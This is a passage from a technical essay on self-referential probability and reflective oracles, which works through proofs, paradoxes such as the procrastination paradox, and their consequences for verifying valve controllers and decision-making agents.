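If we replace 0.3 with 0.5, G describes a relief valve. Let V be the sentence "the valve opens", for a controller that opens the valve if Pr⟨V⟩ is below 0.5 and otherwise keeps it shut. No ordinary number is a correct forecast for this controller, because it never randomizes. The construction can still assign P(V) = 0.5, because Pr⟨V⟩ is infinitesimally below 0.5 in half the models, by weight. This variation across models replaces randomization in the construction, but the controller itself remains deterministic. If an engineer sent it the number 0.5 every minute, the valve would stay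 shut every time.

### The proof

The reflection principle is a fixed-point condition. For any assignment Q, the interval facts about Q are the sentences "a < Pr⟨φ⟩ < b" for which a < Q(φ) < b. Let F(Q) be the set of coherent assignments that assign probability 1 to T and to every interval fact about Q. If P is in F(P), then P assigns probability 1 to every interval fact about itself, as the principle requires.

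On the sentence G, the map F behaves like the contrarian controller. Every assignment in F(Q) gives G probability 0 if Q(G) is above 0.3, and probability 1 if Q(G) is below 0.3. If Q(G) is exactly 0.3, the assignments can give G any probability.

Let S be the set of coherent assignments over L′ that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. Each assignment is an infinite list of numbers, so the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Two assignments are close if they nearly agree on some long finite list of sentences, and a sequence of assignments converges if its values on each sentence converge.

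- **S is non-empty.** T is consistent, so it has a model, in which Pr can mean anything. Give 1 to the sentences that are true in the model and 0 to the rest.
- **S is convex.** Averaging two coherent assignments amounts to averaging their measures over models.
- **S is compact.** The set of all lists of numbers from 0 to 1 is compact, by Tychonoff's theorem. S is a closed part of it, because each rule for coherence is an equation between finitely many values, and such equations survive in the limit.
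- **F(Q) is convex.** If two assignments are both certain of a sentence, so is any average of them.
- **The graph is closed.** Suppose Qₙ → Q and Rₙ → R, with each Rₙ in F(Qₙ), and take an interval fact a < Q(φ) < b. Because the inequalities are strict, Qₙ(φ) also lies between a and b from some n onwards. From there on Rₙ is certain of the fact, so R is too. With closed intervals this breaks down, since Q(φ) could equal a while every Qₙ(φ) lay just below it.

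It remains to show that F(Q) is never empty. Take any model M of T. The axioms of T are written in the old language, which lacks the symbol Pr, so they place no constraint on what Pr means. We can therefore define Pr⟨φ⟩ in M to be the number Q(φ), for every sentence φ. This makes all the interval facts about Q true in M. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in this expanded model, and 0 to the rest, is then in F(Q). (If M lacks irrational numbers, rational values can still satisfy any finite number of the facts. The compactness theorem of logic then supplies a model in which all of them hold together.)

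This step is easy because the new assignment doesn't have to agree with Q about φ. The two assignments coincide only at a fixed point. For example, if Q(G) is 0.8, then Pr⟨G⟩ is 0.8 in M, which makes G false there, so the new assignment gives G probability 0.

The step also reveals a restriction that matters for verification. The theorem as stated doesn't allow axioms that mention Pr, but a world model needs such axioms if it contains a controller that reads its own forecast. A commenter on the announcement proposed a weaker requirement, that T be consistent with the interval facts about every coherent assignment, and the reply from the authors' side was that this looked right. The rule "the valve opens if and only if Pr⟨V⟩ < 0.5" meets this requirement because it can be satisfied whatever the value of Pr⟨V⟩, but an axiom that sets Pr⟨V⟩ to 0.7 does not.

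### A certainty that is false

Let H be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "Pr⟨H⟩ < 1". If P(H) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to "Pr⟨H⟩ < 1", and therefore to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) = 1. This makes H false as a claim about P, even though P assigns it probability 1. For each rational r < 1, P also assigns probability 1 to "Pr⟨H⟩ > r", so the error is smaller than any positive rational.

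A commenter on the announcement worked this out and worried that if the system could itself prove that H has probability 1, it could refute H, making the negation of H a theorem with probability 0. Christiano replied that people can prove P(H) = 1 from outside the system, but the system cannot.

A verifier is exactly sound if it accepts only true claims. A verifier that accepts every claim P is certain of will accept H, so it isn't exactly sound. Whether this does harm depends on the claims the verifier has to check, and a dispute on the forum is relevant to this question.

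Abram Demski objected that the reflection principle runs in only one direction. Schema T has two halves, "if φ, then φ is true" and "if φ is true, then φ", and logicians already had consistent theories that keep one half and drop the other. The reflection principle leads from facts about P to claims about Pr, and Demski asked what prevents P from being certain of every claim of the form "a < Pr⟨φ⟩ < b", which would satisfy the principle trivially. Christiano answered that coherence prevents it, because Pr⟨φ⟩ cannot be both above and below the same number. He added that a converse already follows from the principle:

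if P(x ≤ Pr⟨φ⟩ ≤ y) > 0, then x ≤ P(φ) ≤ y.

To see why, suppose P(φ) were above y. Then P would assign probability 1 to Pr⟨φ⟩ being above y, and so probability 0 to its lying between x and y. The same reasoning applies if P(φ) is below x.

Demski accepted this. Only the difference between < and ≤ remains of his objection. Christiano would have preferred exact statements but thought the loss was modest, and said he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers when he writes code. Another commenter still wanted a proof that nothing better was possible.

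For a plain safety bound, Christiano seems right that an infinitesimal error doesn't matter. If P assigns probability 1 to the claim that the probability of an explosion is below 0.001, the verifier can conclude that it is at most 0.001. The error does matter when a decision depends on it. Suppose a controller opens the valve if the probability that it will open is below 1, and keeps it shut otherwise. "The valve opens" is then the sentence H, to which P assigns probability 1. The controller therefore keeps the valve shut, so P assigns probability 1 to a false statement about the valve, even though its error about the probability is infinitesimal.

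A similar choice arises in theories of truth that let the truth predicate apply to sentences containing it. Factivity is the principle that if A is true, then A. Necessitation is the rule that from a proof of A one may infer that A is true. Together they yield a contradiction, and *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) divides these theories into two families according to which of the two they reject. If we read "P is certain of A" in place of "A is true", Factivity is the principle that fails for H.

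### Several assignments to choose from

The theorem proves that a reflective assignment exists, but there can be many. In *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, Maurmann (2014) set out to analyse sentences that assert their own probable truth. One example is a sentence C equivalent to "Pr⟨C⟩ > 0.5". If P(C) is above 0.5 it must be 1, and if it is below 0.5 it must be 0, while exactly 0.5 is also possible. The reflection principle doesn't select among these three values, which are also the fixed points of the conformer, the controller that opens the valve when the forecast is that it will.

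This freedom can mislead an agent that uses P to make decisions. A commenter on the announcement gave an example using a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1", which therefore has probability 0.1. Option A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. The agent should take A, which is worth 9 on average. But some coherent, reflective assignments give probability 1 to the agent taking B, and also give the sentence a probability above one half *conditional on the agent taking A*. This makes A appear to be worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as predicted, and never discovers the mistake. Another commenter, who had run into the same problem, explained that the reflection principle doesn't constrain beliefs conditional on an action that has probability 0.

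### The principle cannot be part of the theory

To use the reflection principle inside its own proofs, a verifier would need P to assign probability 1 to an inner version of the principle, a single sentence of L′ stating that, for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr⟨φ⟩ < b, then Pr⟨a < Pr⟨φ⟩ < b⟩ = 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that this is impossible, because any coherent and reflective P assigns probability 0 to the conjunction of the inner principle and the statement that Pr is coherent.

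The sentence H gives a short proof. In any model where Pr is coherent, certain of T, and obeys the inner principle, Pr⟨H⟩ must be 1. If it were below 1, the inner principle would make Pr certain of "Pr⟨H⟩ < 1", and hence of H, so Pr⟨H⟩ would be 1. H is therefore false in every such model. But the models in which H is false have total weight 0, since P(H) = 1.

The researchers had hoped for a small positive probability, because an agent could then condition on the principle repeatedly, gaining reflective power each time. Ordinary conditioning doesn't work on a sentence with probability 0. Some of the requirements are compatible. For instance, a coherent, reflective P can assign probability 1 to the coherence of Pr, as long as it doesn't also have to accept the inner principle. In the comments, Christiano sketched why even an inner principle with a small fixed margin of error would probably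 fail, but he hadn't checked the details.

A related problem arises in epistemology. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* starts from a very weak principle about rational credence, the degree of belief that an ideally rational thinker would have. The principle is that the conjunction "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" should itself have credence 0. Let A be a sentence equivalent to "the rational credence in A is 0". The conjunction is then equivalent to A, so A has credence 0. But that is equivalent to A, so we have proved A, and a sentence we have proved should not have credence 0.

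The 2013 logic keeps Schechter's weak principle. The conjunction of A and Pr⟨A⟩ = 0 has probability 0 if P(A) is 0, and also if P(A) is positive, since P then assigns probability 1 to Pr⟨A⟩ being positive. The paradox fails at its last step. People who know that P is reflective can prove that P(A) = 0, but this proof isn't available within P, which assigns probability 1 to Pr⟨A⟩ being a tiny positive number.

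### Infinitesimals and ω-consistency

Ordinary arithmetic has no number that is below 1 but above every term of the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …. P assigns probability 1 to Pr⟨H⟩ being such a number. P must therefore assign probability 1 to nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "natural numbers" larger than 1, 2, 3 and all the rest. The reciprocals of these extra numbers are infinitesimal.

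*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective P over a theory that includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, gives standard theories a total probability of 0. It credits the result to Benja Fallenstein. The proof depends on countable additivity, the rule that lets probabilities add up over an infinite sequence of events. For each positive rational ε, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr⟨H⟩ lies between 1 − ε and 1. By countable additivity, P also assigns probability 1 to all these statements holding at once, but no standard theory satisfies them all.

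The conclusion no longer follows if we require only that probabilities add up over finitely many events. The same post constructs a finitely additive measure over only standard theories that satisfies a form of the reflection principle. Under this measure, each statement "Pr⟨H⟩ is above 1 − ε but below 1" has probability 1, although no theory in the collection satisfies all of these statements. The measure resembles the forecast that kept moving the valve's first opening to a later day.

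The sentences to which P assigns probability 1 also form an ω-inconsistent theory. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some natural number has a property and also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr⟨H⟩ is below 1, and therefore to the claim that Pr⟨H⟩ is below 1 − 1/n for some n. But for each particular n, P also assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr⟨H⟩ is at least 1 − 1/n. Although such a theory is consistent, a verifier shouldn't trust it on claims of the form "this will happen at some time".

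### Always later

Relief valves can seize up if they stay shut for years, so suppose a regulation requires the controller to open the valve at least once, with no deadline. Opening the valve wastes steam, so the controller opens it in minute n if and only if it assigns probability less than 1 to opening it in some later minute. Let Aₙ be "the valve opens in minute n" and Bₙ be "the valve opens in some minute after n". Then Aₙ is equivalent to "Pr⟨Bₙ⟩ < 1".

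1. Suppose P(Bₙ) is below 1 for some n.
2. An opening after minute n + 1 is also an opening after minute n, so P(Bₙ₊₁) is below 1 as well.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that Pr⟨Bₙ₊₁⟩ < 1, which is equivalent to Aₙ₊₁. So P is certain that the valve opens in minute n + 1.
4. Then P is certain of Bₙ, which contradicts Step 1.

So P(Bₙ) = 1 for every n. A controller that reads these probabilities never opens the valve, because the probability that it will open the valve later is always 1. Yet a verifier that uses P will certify that the controller complies with the regulation. A margin doesn't help. If the controller waits whenever the probability of a later opening is at least 0.99, the same four steps show that it always waits.

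This is a version of the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein studied for the 2013 logic. The problem also arises without probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

Researchers disagree about how serious the paradox is. In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter found it hard to take seriously because infinite situations are unlikely and many reasoning systems fail in them. The reply was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the thing done is to do it now, and that a formal system which misses this has failed to capture human reasoning. Both agreed that infinite postponement causes the paradox. If the regulation sets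 a deadline, no later opening is possible in the last minute, so the controller opens the valve then. Another suggestion was to give the agent goals in which sufficiently late actions hardly count.

### No program computes the assignment

The proof using Kakutani's theorem gives no way to calculate P, and no other proof could, because no program can compute a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic. This holds even in a language without the symbol Pr, so reflection is not the cause.

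Suppose a program could approximate P(φ) as closely as we liked. Then we could write a program K that approximates P(φ) to within 0.1 and outputs "yes" if the result is above one half and "no" otherwise. K would output "yes" on every theorem and "no" on every sentence that the axioms refute. Now take a sentence D equivalent to "K outputs 'no' on D". If K outputs "no" on D, we can prove this from the axioms by following the computation step by step, so D is a theorem and K should have output "yes". If K outputs "yes" on D, we can refute D from the axioms in the same way, so K should have output "no".

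*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* states that the logically consistent outcomes have a total probability of zero under any computable probability distribution. A computer can therefore never recognise all the consequences of what it believes, though it need not believe outright contradictions. Logical induction is a computable method that works within this constraint, since its probabilities become coherent only in the limit.

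### Leaving some probabilities open

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) leaves some sentences undecided, an approach that Christiano and colleagues had criticised. It adapts a construction that Saul Kripke devised for truth in 1975. The process that produces the fixed point only adds to what is already decided, so the argument needs neither convexity nor continuity.

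The construction starts from a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over the worlds. Suppose a boiler has high pressure in one world and low pressure in another, and both worlds assign these two worlds weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At the start, only sentences without the probability symbol have truth values. In the next round, "the probability of high pressure is above 0.5" becomes true, because the high-pressure world has weight 0.6. In the round after that, the statement that this sentence has probability 1 becomes true. Later rounds settle more sentences and never change a truth value already assigned, so the process is monotone. After enough rounds, possibly infinitely many, another round adds nothing, and that stage is the fixed point.

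The sentence G, "the probability of G is below 0.3", never gets a truth value. G can become true only if the worlds where it is already false weigh more than 0.7, and false only if the worlds where it is already true weigh at least 0.3. Both conditions require G to have a truth value in some worlds already, so neither can be met first. At the fixed point we can assert that the probability of G is at least 0 and at most 1, but not that it is above 0 or below 1.

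| Sentence | Christiano and colleagues | Campbell-Moore, smallest fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| G: my probability is below 0.3 | 0.3 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| H: my probability is below 1 | 1, although H is then false | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| C: my probability is above 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| The pressure is high | not fixed by the theorem | exactly 0.6 |

Campbell-Moore also changes how the theory expresses an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities. Following the philosopher Johannes Stern, she uses a separate truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. The principle then becomes, roughly, that if it is *true* that φ has a probability of at least r, then this truth has probability 1. The only true statements about G's probability are that it lies between 0 and 1, so the principle requires nothing of G that could lead to a contradiction.

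Neither construction is computable. Campbell-Moore's settles every sentence of ordinary arithmetic before the first round, and no program can decide them all. In practice, the two constructions give a verifier different information about a controller. Suppose again that the controller opens the valve if the probability of V is below 0.5 and keeps it shut otherwise. The 2013 logic gives V a probability of 0.5, which is useful only if the real valve opens half the time. Campbell-Moore's bounds of 0 and 1 rule out neither valve position, so the verifier would have to prove the boiler safe both with the valve open and with it shut.

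## Choosing a construction for programs: reflective oracles

A truth predicate suits a world model made of axioms. Many world models are instead simulators in which the controller is one program among several. A forecast then has to give output probabilities for every program, including programs that read the forecast. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about these probabilities, and the programs themselves can call it.

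Reflective oracles grew out of work on truth predicates. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) used logic to move towards a model of perfect Bayesian agents. Christiano liked the model but worried that few readers would follow it in that form. In a comment, he mentioned a presentation closer to computer science, which he had discussed with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and later worked on with Jessica Taylor. Fallenstein and colleagues published the full version in 2015.

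### What the oracle answers

A probabilistic oracle machine is an ordinary program with two extra instructions. One tosses a coin that lands heads with any chosen rational probability. The other sends a query to an oracle O and receives 0 or 1. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It means "Does M return 1 with probability above p?"

Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M returns 1 when its own calls go to O. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every p and every program M that halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1:

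- if P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1;
- if P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

If P(M = 1) equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any odds. The odds for a given query never change, but the oracle randomizes independently on each call, so a program that sends the same query twice may receive two different answers.

### The liar program

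Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a program L that asks what it will return and then returns the opposite:

L = 1 − O(L, 0.5).

If 1 means "open the valve", L is the contrarian controller. It opens the valve when the oracle answers that the valve is unlikely to open.

1. Suppose P(L = 1) is above 0.5. The oracle then always answers 1, so L always returns 0, and P(L = 1) is 0, a contradiction.
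2. Suppose P(L = 1) is below 0.5. The oracle then always answers 0, so L always returns 1, another contradiction.
3. So P(L = 1) is 0.5. Since L returns 1 exactly when the answer is 0, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.5.

The randomness that makes the forecast true comes from the oracle, since L's code contains no coin toss. Kakutani's theorem guaranteed a correct forecast for the valve only on the assumption that the controller could toss a coin with the right bias at a tie.

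If L queries the oracle with 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same steps give P(L = 1) = 0.3, and the oracle has to return 1 with probability 0.7. A conformer that returns O(C, 0.5), where C is its own code, opens the valve with probability 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which reflective oracle is used.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The liar is one program, and an oracle has to cope with all programs at once. The existence proof in the paper's appendix uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Each point of the space is a pair of functions:

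- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p);
- eval(M) is a candidate for the probability that M returns 1.

Most pairs (query, eval) are inconsistent. For example, eval might assign 0.9 to a program that always returns 0. The set-valued map f takes each pair to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that follow from it by two rules.

The rule for query′ compares each threshold p with eval(M), the old output probability of M. If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) is 1. If eval(M) < p, it is 0. If the two are equal, it can be any value from 0 to 1.

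The rule for eval′ makes the value of eval′(M) depend on M's first step of computation. The proof treats a program and the current contents of its memory as a single object, so after that step M has become another program.

| First step of M | eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step that leads to N | eval(N) |
| A coin toss that leads to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
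| A query (K, p) that leads to N on answer 1 and to N′ on answer 0 | q · eval(N) + (1 − q) · eval(N′), where q = query(K, p) |
| M halts with output 1 | 1 |
| M halts with output 0 | 0 |
| M halts with any other output | anything from 0 to 1 |

Apart from assembling its own code, the liar program L makes one query, then halts with 0 if the answer is 1 and with 1 if the answer is 0. At a fixed point, eval(L) is therefore q · 0 + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q, where q = query(L, 0.5). The rule for queries makes q equal to 1 if eval(L) is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below. But eval(L) would be 0 if q were 1, and 1 if q were 0, so both cases contradict the rule. Hence eval(L) is 0.5, and so is q.

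**The conditions of the theorem.** A pair (query, eval) is an infinite list of numbers from 0 to 1. The set of all such lists is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, like the set of sentence-probability lists in the 2013 logic. Each rule either sets a number to one value or leaves it free between 0 and 1, so the set f(query, eval) is non-empty, closed and convex.

**The graph is closed.** The rules for eval′ are equations between a few numbers, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, the argument is the same as for the 2013 logic. If a sequence of pairs converges to (query, eval) and eval(M) is above p, then the sequence's values of eval(M) are eventually above p too. From then on, the only permitted value of query′(M, p) is 1, so the limit is also 1. If eval(M) is below p, the same argument gives 0. If eval(M) equals p, every value is permitted, so there is nothing to check.

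The liar has a fixed point because the oracle can randomize in this last case. If the definition required the answer 1 at equality, the graph would have a gap, as it did for the contrarian with a fixed rule for ties, and there would be no fixed point.

Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) that an argument from sequences is enough only if a notion of distance describes which points of the space are close. This condition holds here because there are only countably many programs and thresholds.

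**From the fixed point to the oracle.** Kakutani's theorem supplies a pair with (query, eval) in f(query, eval). Let O answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). We still have to prove that eval(M) is the real output probability of M, since the rules only relate each program to its next step. The proof is by induction on the number of steps T. The claim is that eval(M) is

- at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and
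- at most the probability that M does not return 0 within T steps.

For T = 0 this says that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. If it holds for T steps, it also holds for T + 1, because eval(M) is an average of the values for the programs that M can become after one step, weighted by their probabilities. As T grows without limit, the bounds become

P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M ≠ 0),

where M ≠ 0 includes the case in which M never halts. If M is certain to halt with 0 or 1, the two bounds coincide, so eval(M) is P(M = 1), and the rule for query′ becomes the definition of a reflective oracle.

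The paper proves a slightly stronger theorem, which lets one prescribe the oracle's answers outside any chosen set of queries and still have it be reflective on that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that if some programs send queries only about one another, and someone finds answers by hand that are reflective for these programs, then some full reflective oracle has the same answers. For instance, each of the conformer's three forecasts belongs to some reflective oracle. A verifier can therefore work on a small closed system of controllers and ignore the rest of the infinite list.

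### Programs that may never halt

Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.4, returns 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. Its output distribution is defective because the probabilities add up to only 0.7. The inequality above places eval(M) between 0.4 and 0.7, because P(M ≠ 0) includes the 0.3 for running forever. If eval(M) is 0.6, the oracle behaves as if the program returned 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. This completes the distribution by dividing the missing 0.3 between the two outputs.

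The definition doesn't specify how to divide the missing probability. If a program's value is defined only in terms of itself, its only constraint is eval(M) = eval(M), which any value satisfies, as with the sentence "This sentence is true".

Reporting that the program never halts would be more informative, but *Multibit reflective oracles* explains why no oracle can do this for programs that have access to it. Such a program could ask whether it will loop forever and then do the opposite. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) prove in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles. A reflective oracle makes definite statements about what programs output, but the paper explains that its random answers remove enough information to keep it from being a halting oracle.

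### Recovering a probability by binary search

The oracle answers only 0 or 1, but Wyeth and colleagues describe how a program can use it to find an output probability to any precision. The answers switch from 1 to 0 at a cutoff value. If the queried program is certain to halt with 0 or 1, the cutoff is its probability of returning 1. The querying program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly queries the midpoint, keeping the upper half if the answer is 1 and the lower half if it is 0.

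If the cutoff is 0.3, queries at the thresholds 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 return 0, 1, 0 and 0, which places the cutoff between 0.25 and 0.3125. Ten queries reduce the width of the interval to less than 0.001. The search never runs M, so it works even when M calls the oracle about the program doing the search.

A random answer doesn't stop the search from converging to the right value. For the liar, the answer to the query at 0.5 is a coin toss. If the answer is 1, the search continues above 0.5, where every later query gets the answer 0, so the interval shrinks towards 0.5 from above. If the answer is 0, the interval shrinks towards 0.5 from below.

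The search can approximate the cutoff as closely as we like but cannot establish that it is exactly 0.5, and this limit blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a controller searches for its own cutoff until the interval containing it lies strictly above or below 0.5. It then keeps the valve shut if the interval is above 0.5 and opens it if the interval is below. If the cutoff were above 0.5, the search would stop and the valve would stay shut, which requires a cutoff of 0. If it were below 0.5, the search would stop and the valve would open, which requires a cutoff of 1. So the cutoff is exactly 0.5, and the search never stops. The valve therefore never opens, even though the oracle's forecast is 0.5. A verifier should prove that a controller halts before relying on the oracle's forecast for it.

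With random thresholds, a program can also respond gradually to its own forecast. Let D pick one of the thousand thresholds 0.0005, 0.0015, …, 0.9995 at random and query the oracle about its own code at that threshold. The oracle answers 1 about as often as D opens the valve. If D opens the valve with probability 0.1 after a 1 and 0.9 after a 0, it behaves like the damped controller. At the fixed point of 0.5, exactly half the thresholds lie below 0.5, so the oracle answers 1 half the time and D opens the valve with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5.

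### An agent that decides with one query

So far the controllers have followed fixed rules. Fallenstein and colleagues also build an agent that chooses the better of two actions, 0 and 1, in a world that contains it.

Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's action set to a and returns the outcome. Let u assign each outcome a utility, which is a rational number from 0 to 1. Running W to compare the actions could start the same endless loop as in Matching Pennies, because W may contain other agents that compare their own actions by simulation.

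The paper avoids this with a program E, which the agent never runs. E simulates W(1) and W(0), computes

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2,

and returns 1 with that probability. The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1, so the formula gives a number from 0 to 1, and two equally good actions give one half. The agent A consists of a single query:

A = O(E, 1/2).

In the paper's example, the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If these amounts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, E returns 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4. This is below one half, so the oracle returns 0, and the agent takes the $20.

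By Theorem 3.1, A returns an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). E returns 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below one half exactly when action 0 does. The two conditions of reflectivity therefore require A to take the better action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may randomize, and so may the agent.

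The theorem assumes that W(0) and W(1) are certain to halt. Other agents of this kind don't prevent this, because each makes one oracle call and stops. For three or more actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on.

### Several agents and Nash equilibrium

The same construction works when the world contains several such agents. Agent i has its own utility function and its own program Eᵢ, which varies agent i's action and lets the other agents' programs run. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. The agents play a game in which each agent's payoff from a combination of actions is its expected utility in the simulated world. By Theorem 4.1, the probabilities s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium of this game if and only if O is reflective on the queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

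In the boiler example, the valve and the burner are two agents. The valve gets utility 1 if it opens while the flame is high or stays shut while the flame is low, and 0 otherwise. The burner's goal is to save fuel, and it gets utility 1 if it lowers the flame when the valve opens or keeps the flame high when the valve stays shut. Let v be the probability that the valve opens and b the probability that the burner lowers the flame.

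1. Opening the valve has expected utility 1 − b and keeping it shut has b. The valve's program E therefore returns 1 with probability ((1 − b) − b + 1)/2 = 1 − b.
2. Lowering the flame has expected utility v and keeping it high has 1 − v, so the burner's program E returns 1 with probability v.
3. These are the payoffs of Matching Pennies, so the only equilibrium is v = b = 0.5. Both programs E then return 1 with probability one half, and the oracle answers both queries at random.

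Neither agent's program contains a coin flip or any instruction to look for an equilibrium. The equilibrium isn't necessarily safe. The two oracle calls are independent, so the valve is shut while the flame is high in a quarter of all minutes. A verifier can calculate that fraction from the two forecasts, and it may well violate the specification.

Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. I think the result achieves less when a game has several equilibria. If the two agents wanted to match each other, they could settle on 0, 0.5 or 1, and the oracle determines which. The agents agree from the start because they share the oracle, but the theorem doesn't explain how separately built machines would come to share one.

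### What later definitions changed

The 2015 conditions do not fully determine the oracle's answers about programs that may not halt. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.4 and never halts with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.4 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomize with any probability at each threshold in between. A binary search can then end at a different point each time, so the completed probability has to be an average over searches.

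Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff, with randomization only at the cutoff, and call such oracles "step" reflective oracles. The fixed point in the 2015 proof already has this form, with eval(M) as the cutoff. Because there is only one cutoff, a search always converges to the same number.

They also extend the definition from two outputs to any finite alphabet. Suppose a valve can be shut, half open or open, and its program returns these with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and otherwise never halts. If the oracle chose a cutoff for each output separately, it could add the missing 0.6 to all three, and the cutoffs would total 2.2. The new definition therefore requires the cutoffs to add up to 1. To adapt the existence proof, they only need to restrict eval from the start to lists of probabilities that sum to 1.

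Different agents may have different sets of actions, so Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle and give every output symbol a type. If a valve program returns a burner setting, the oracle treats this like a failure to halt and redistributes the probability among the valve positions. Separate oracles for the valve and the burner would not work, because each would have to answer questions about programs that call the other.

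Much of this work serves theories of ideal prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts data by averaging over all programs that might produce them, giving shorter programs more weight, and AIXI is an ideal agent that plans with such predictions. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* notes that AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it cannot accurately model another AIXI as an opponent. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't solve the problem, because the best predictor of programs that call it needs a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the programs it predicts. Kusum adopts the step definition, and her programs store each approximation they get from the oracle so that repeated requests return the same number.

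*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the 2015 paper, agents instead follow causal decision theory, because the simulation W(a) changes the agent's action and leaves the other programs as they are. The two rules can lead to different choices when two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. The 2015 agents defect, as Theorem 4.1 requires, while an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does can reasonably cooperate. A reflective oracle makes the agents' forecasts consistent, but a verifier also has to know their decision rule to work out what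 they will do.

In the same paper, Meulemans and colleagues object to the arbitrary way reflective oracles complete distributions. When a predictor averages over all programs, those that never halt contribute made-up probabilities. The researchers concede that this does little harm if the program describing the real environment always halts. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose oracle answers questions only about the averaged prediction and leaves out the missing probability. However, all agents must start from the same weights on programs, and each program can make only a limited number of oracle calls per output, so exact planning over an unlimited future is impossible.

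### Programs or sentences

Reflective oracles and probabilistic truth predicates both give the contrarian a forecast of 0.5, but they differ in what happens when a controller acts on the forecast.

| The controller opens the valve if its probability of opening is | 2013 logic | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | forecast 0.5, but a controller that reads "0.5" keeps the valve shut | forecast 0.5, and the valve opens half the time |
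| below 1 | forecast 1, but a controller that reads "1" keeps the valve shut | forecast 1, and the valve always opens |

The oracle does better in the second row because the controller makes its comparison by sending the oracle the query (M, 1), where M is the controller's own code. The controller's probability of opening the valve equals the threshold of 1, so the oracle can answer 0, and this answer makes the controller open the valve as forecast. In the logic, the forecast is infinitesimally less than 1, and no number sent to a real controller can express that difference.

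A reflective oracle is therefore the natural choice for a simulator whose programs halt and toss coins. Its forecasts are ordinary numbers that match the programs' actual output frequencies, and binary search can recover them. The controller must get its comparisons from the oracle, because a controller that reads a number from a file and applies its own rule for ties is a different program with a different self-prediction map.

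Specifications with quantifiers over unlimited time are harder to express as programs. For "the pressure never exceeds the limit", a monitoring program can return 0 at the first breach, but if there is no breach it runs forever. The oracle's cutoff for this program lies between 0 and the true probability that no breach ever occurs, so it is never too high, but it can be 0 even for a perfectly safe boiler. For "the valve opens at some time", a program can return 1 at the first opening and otherwise run forever. Its cutoff lies between the true probability and 1, so a valve that never opens can have a forecast of 1. The controller that waits as long as a later opening is likely enough can therefore wait forever under a reflective oracle too. A deadline solves the problem, because the program then halts and its forecast is exact.

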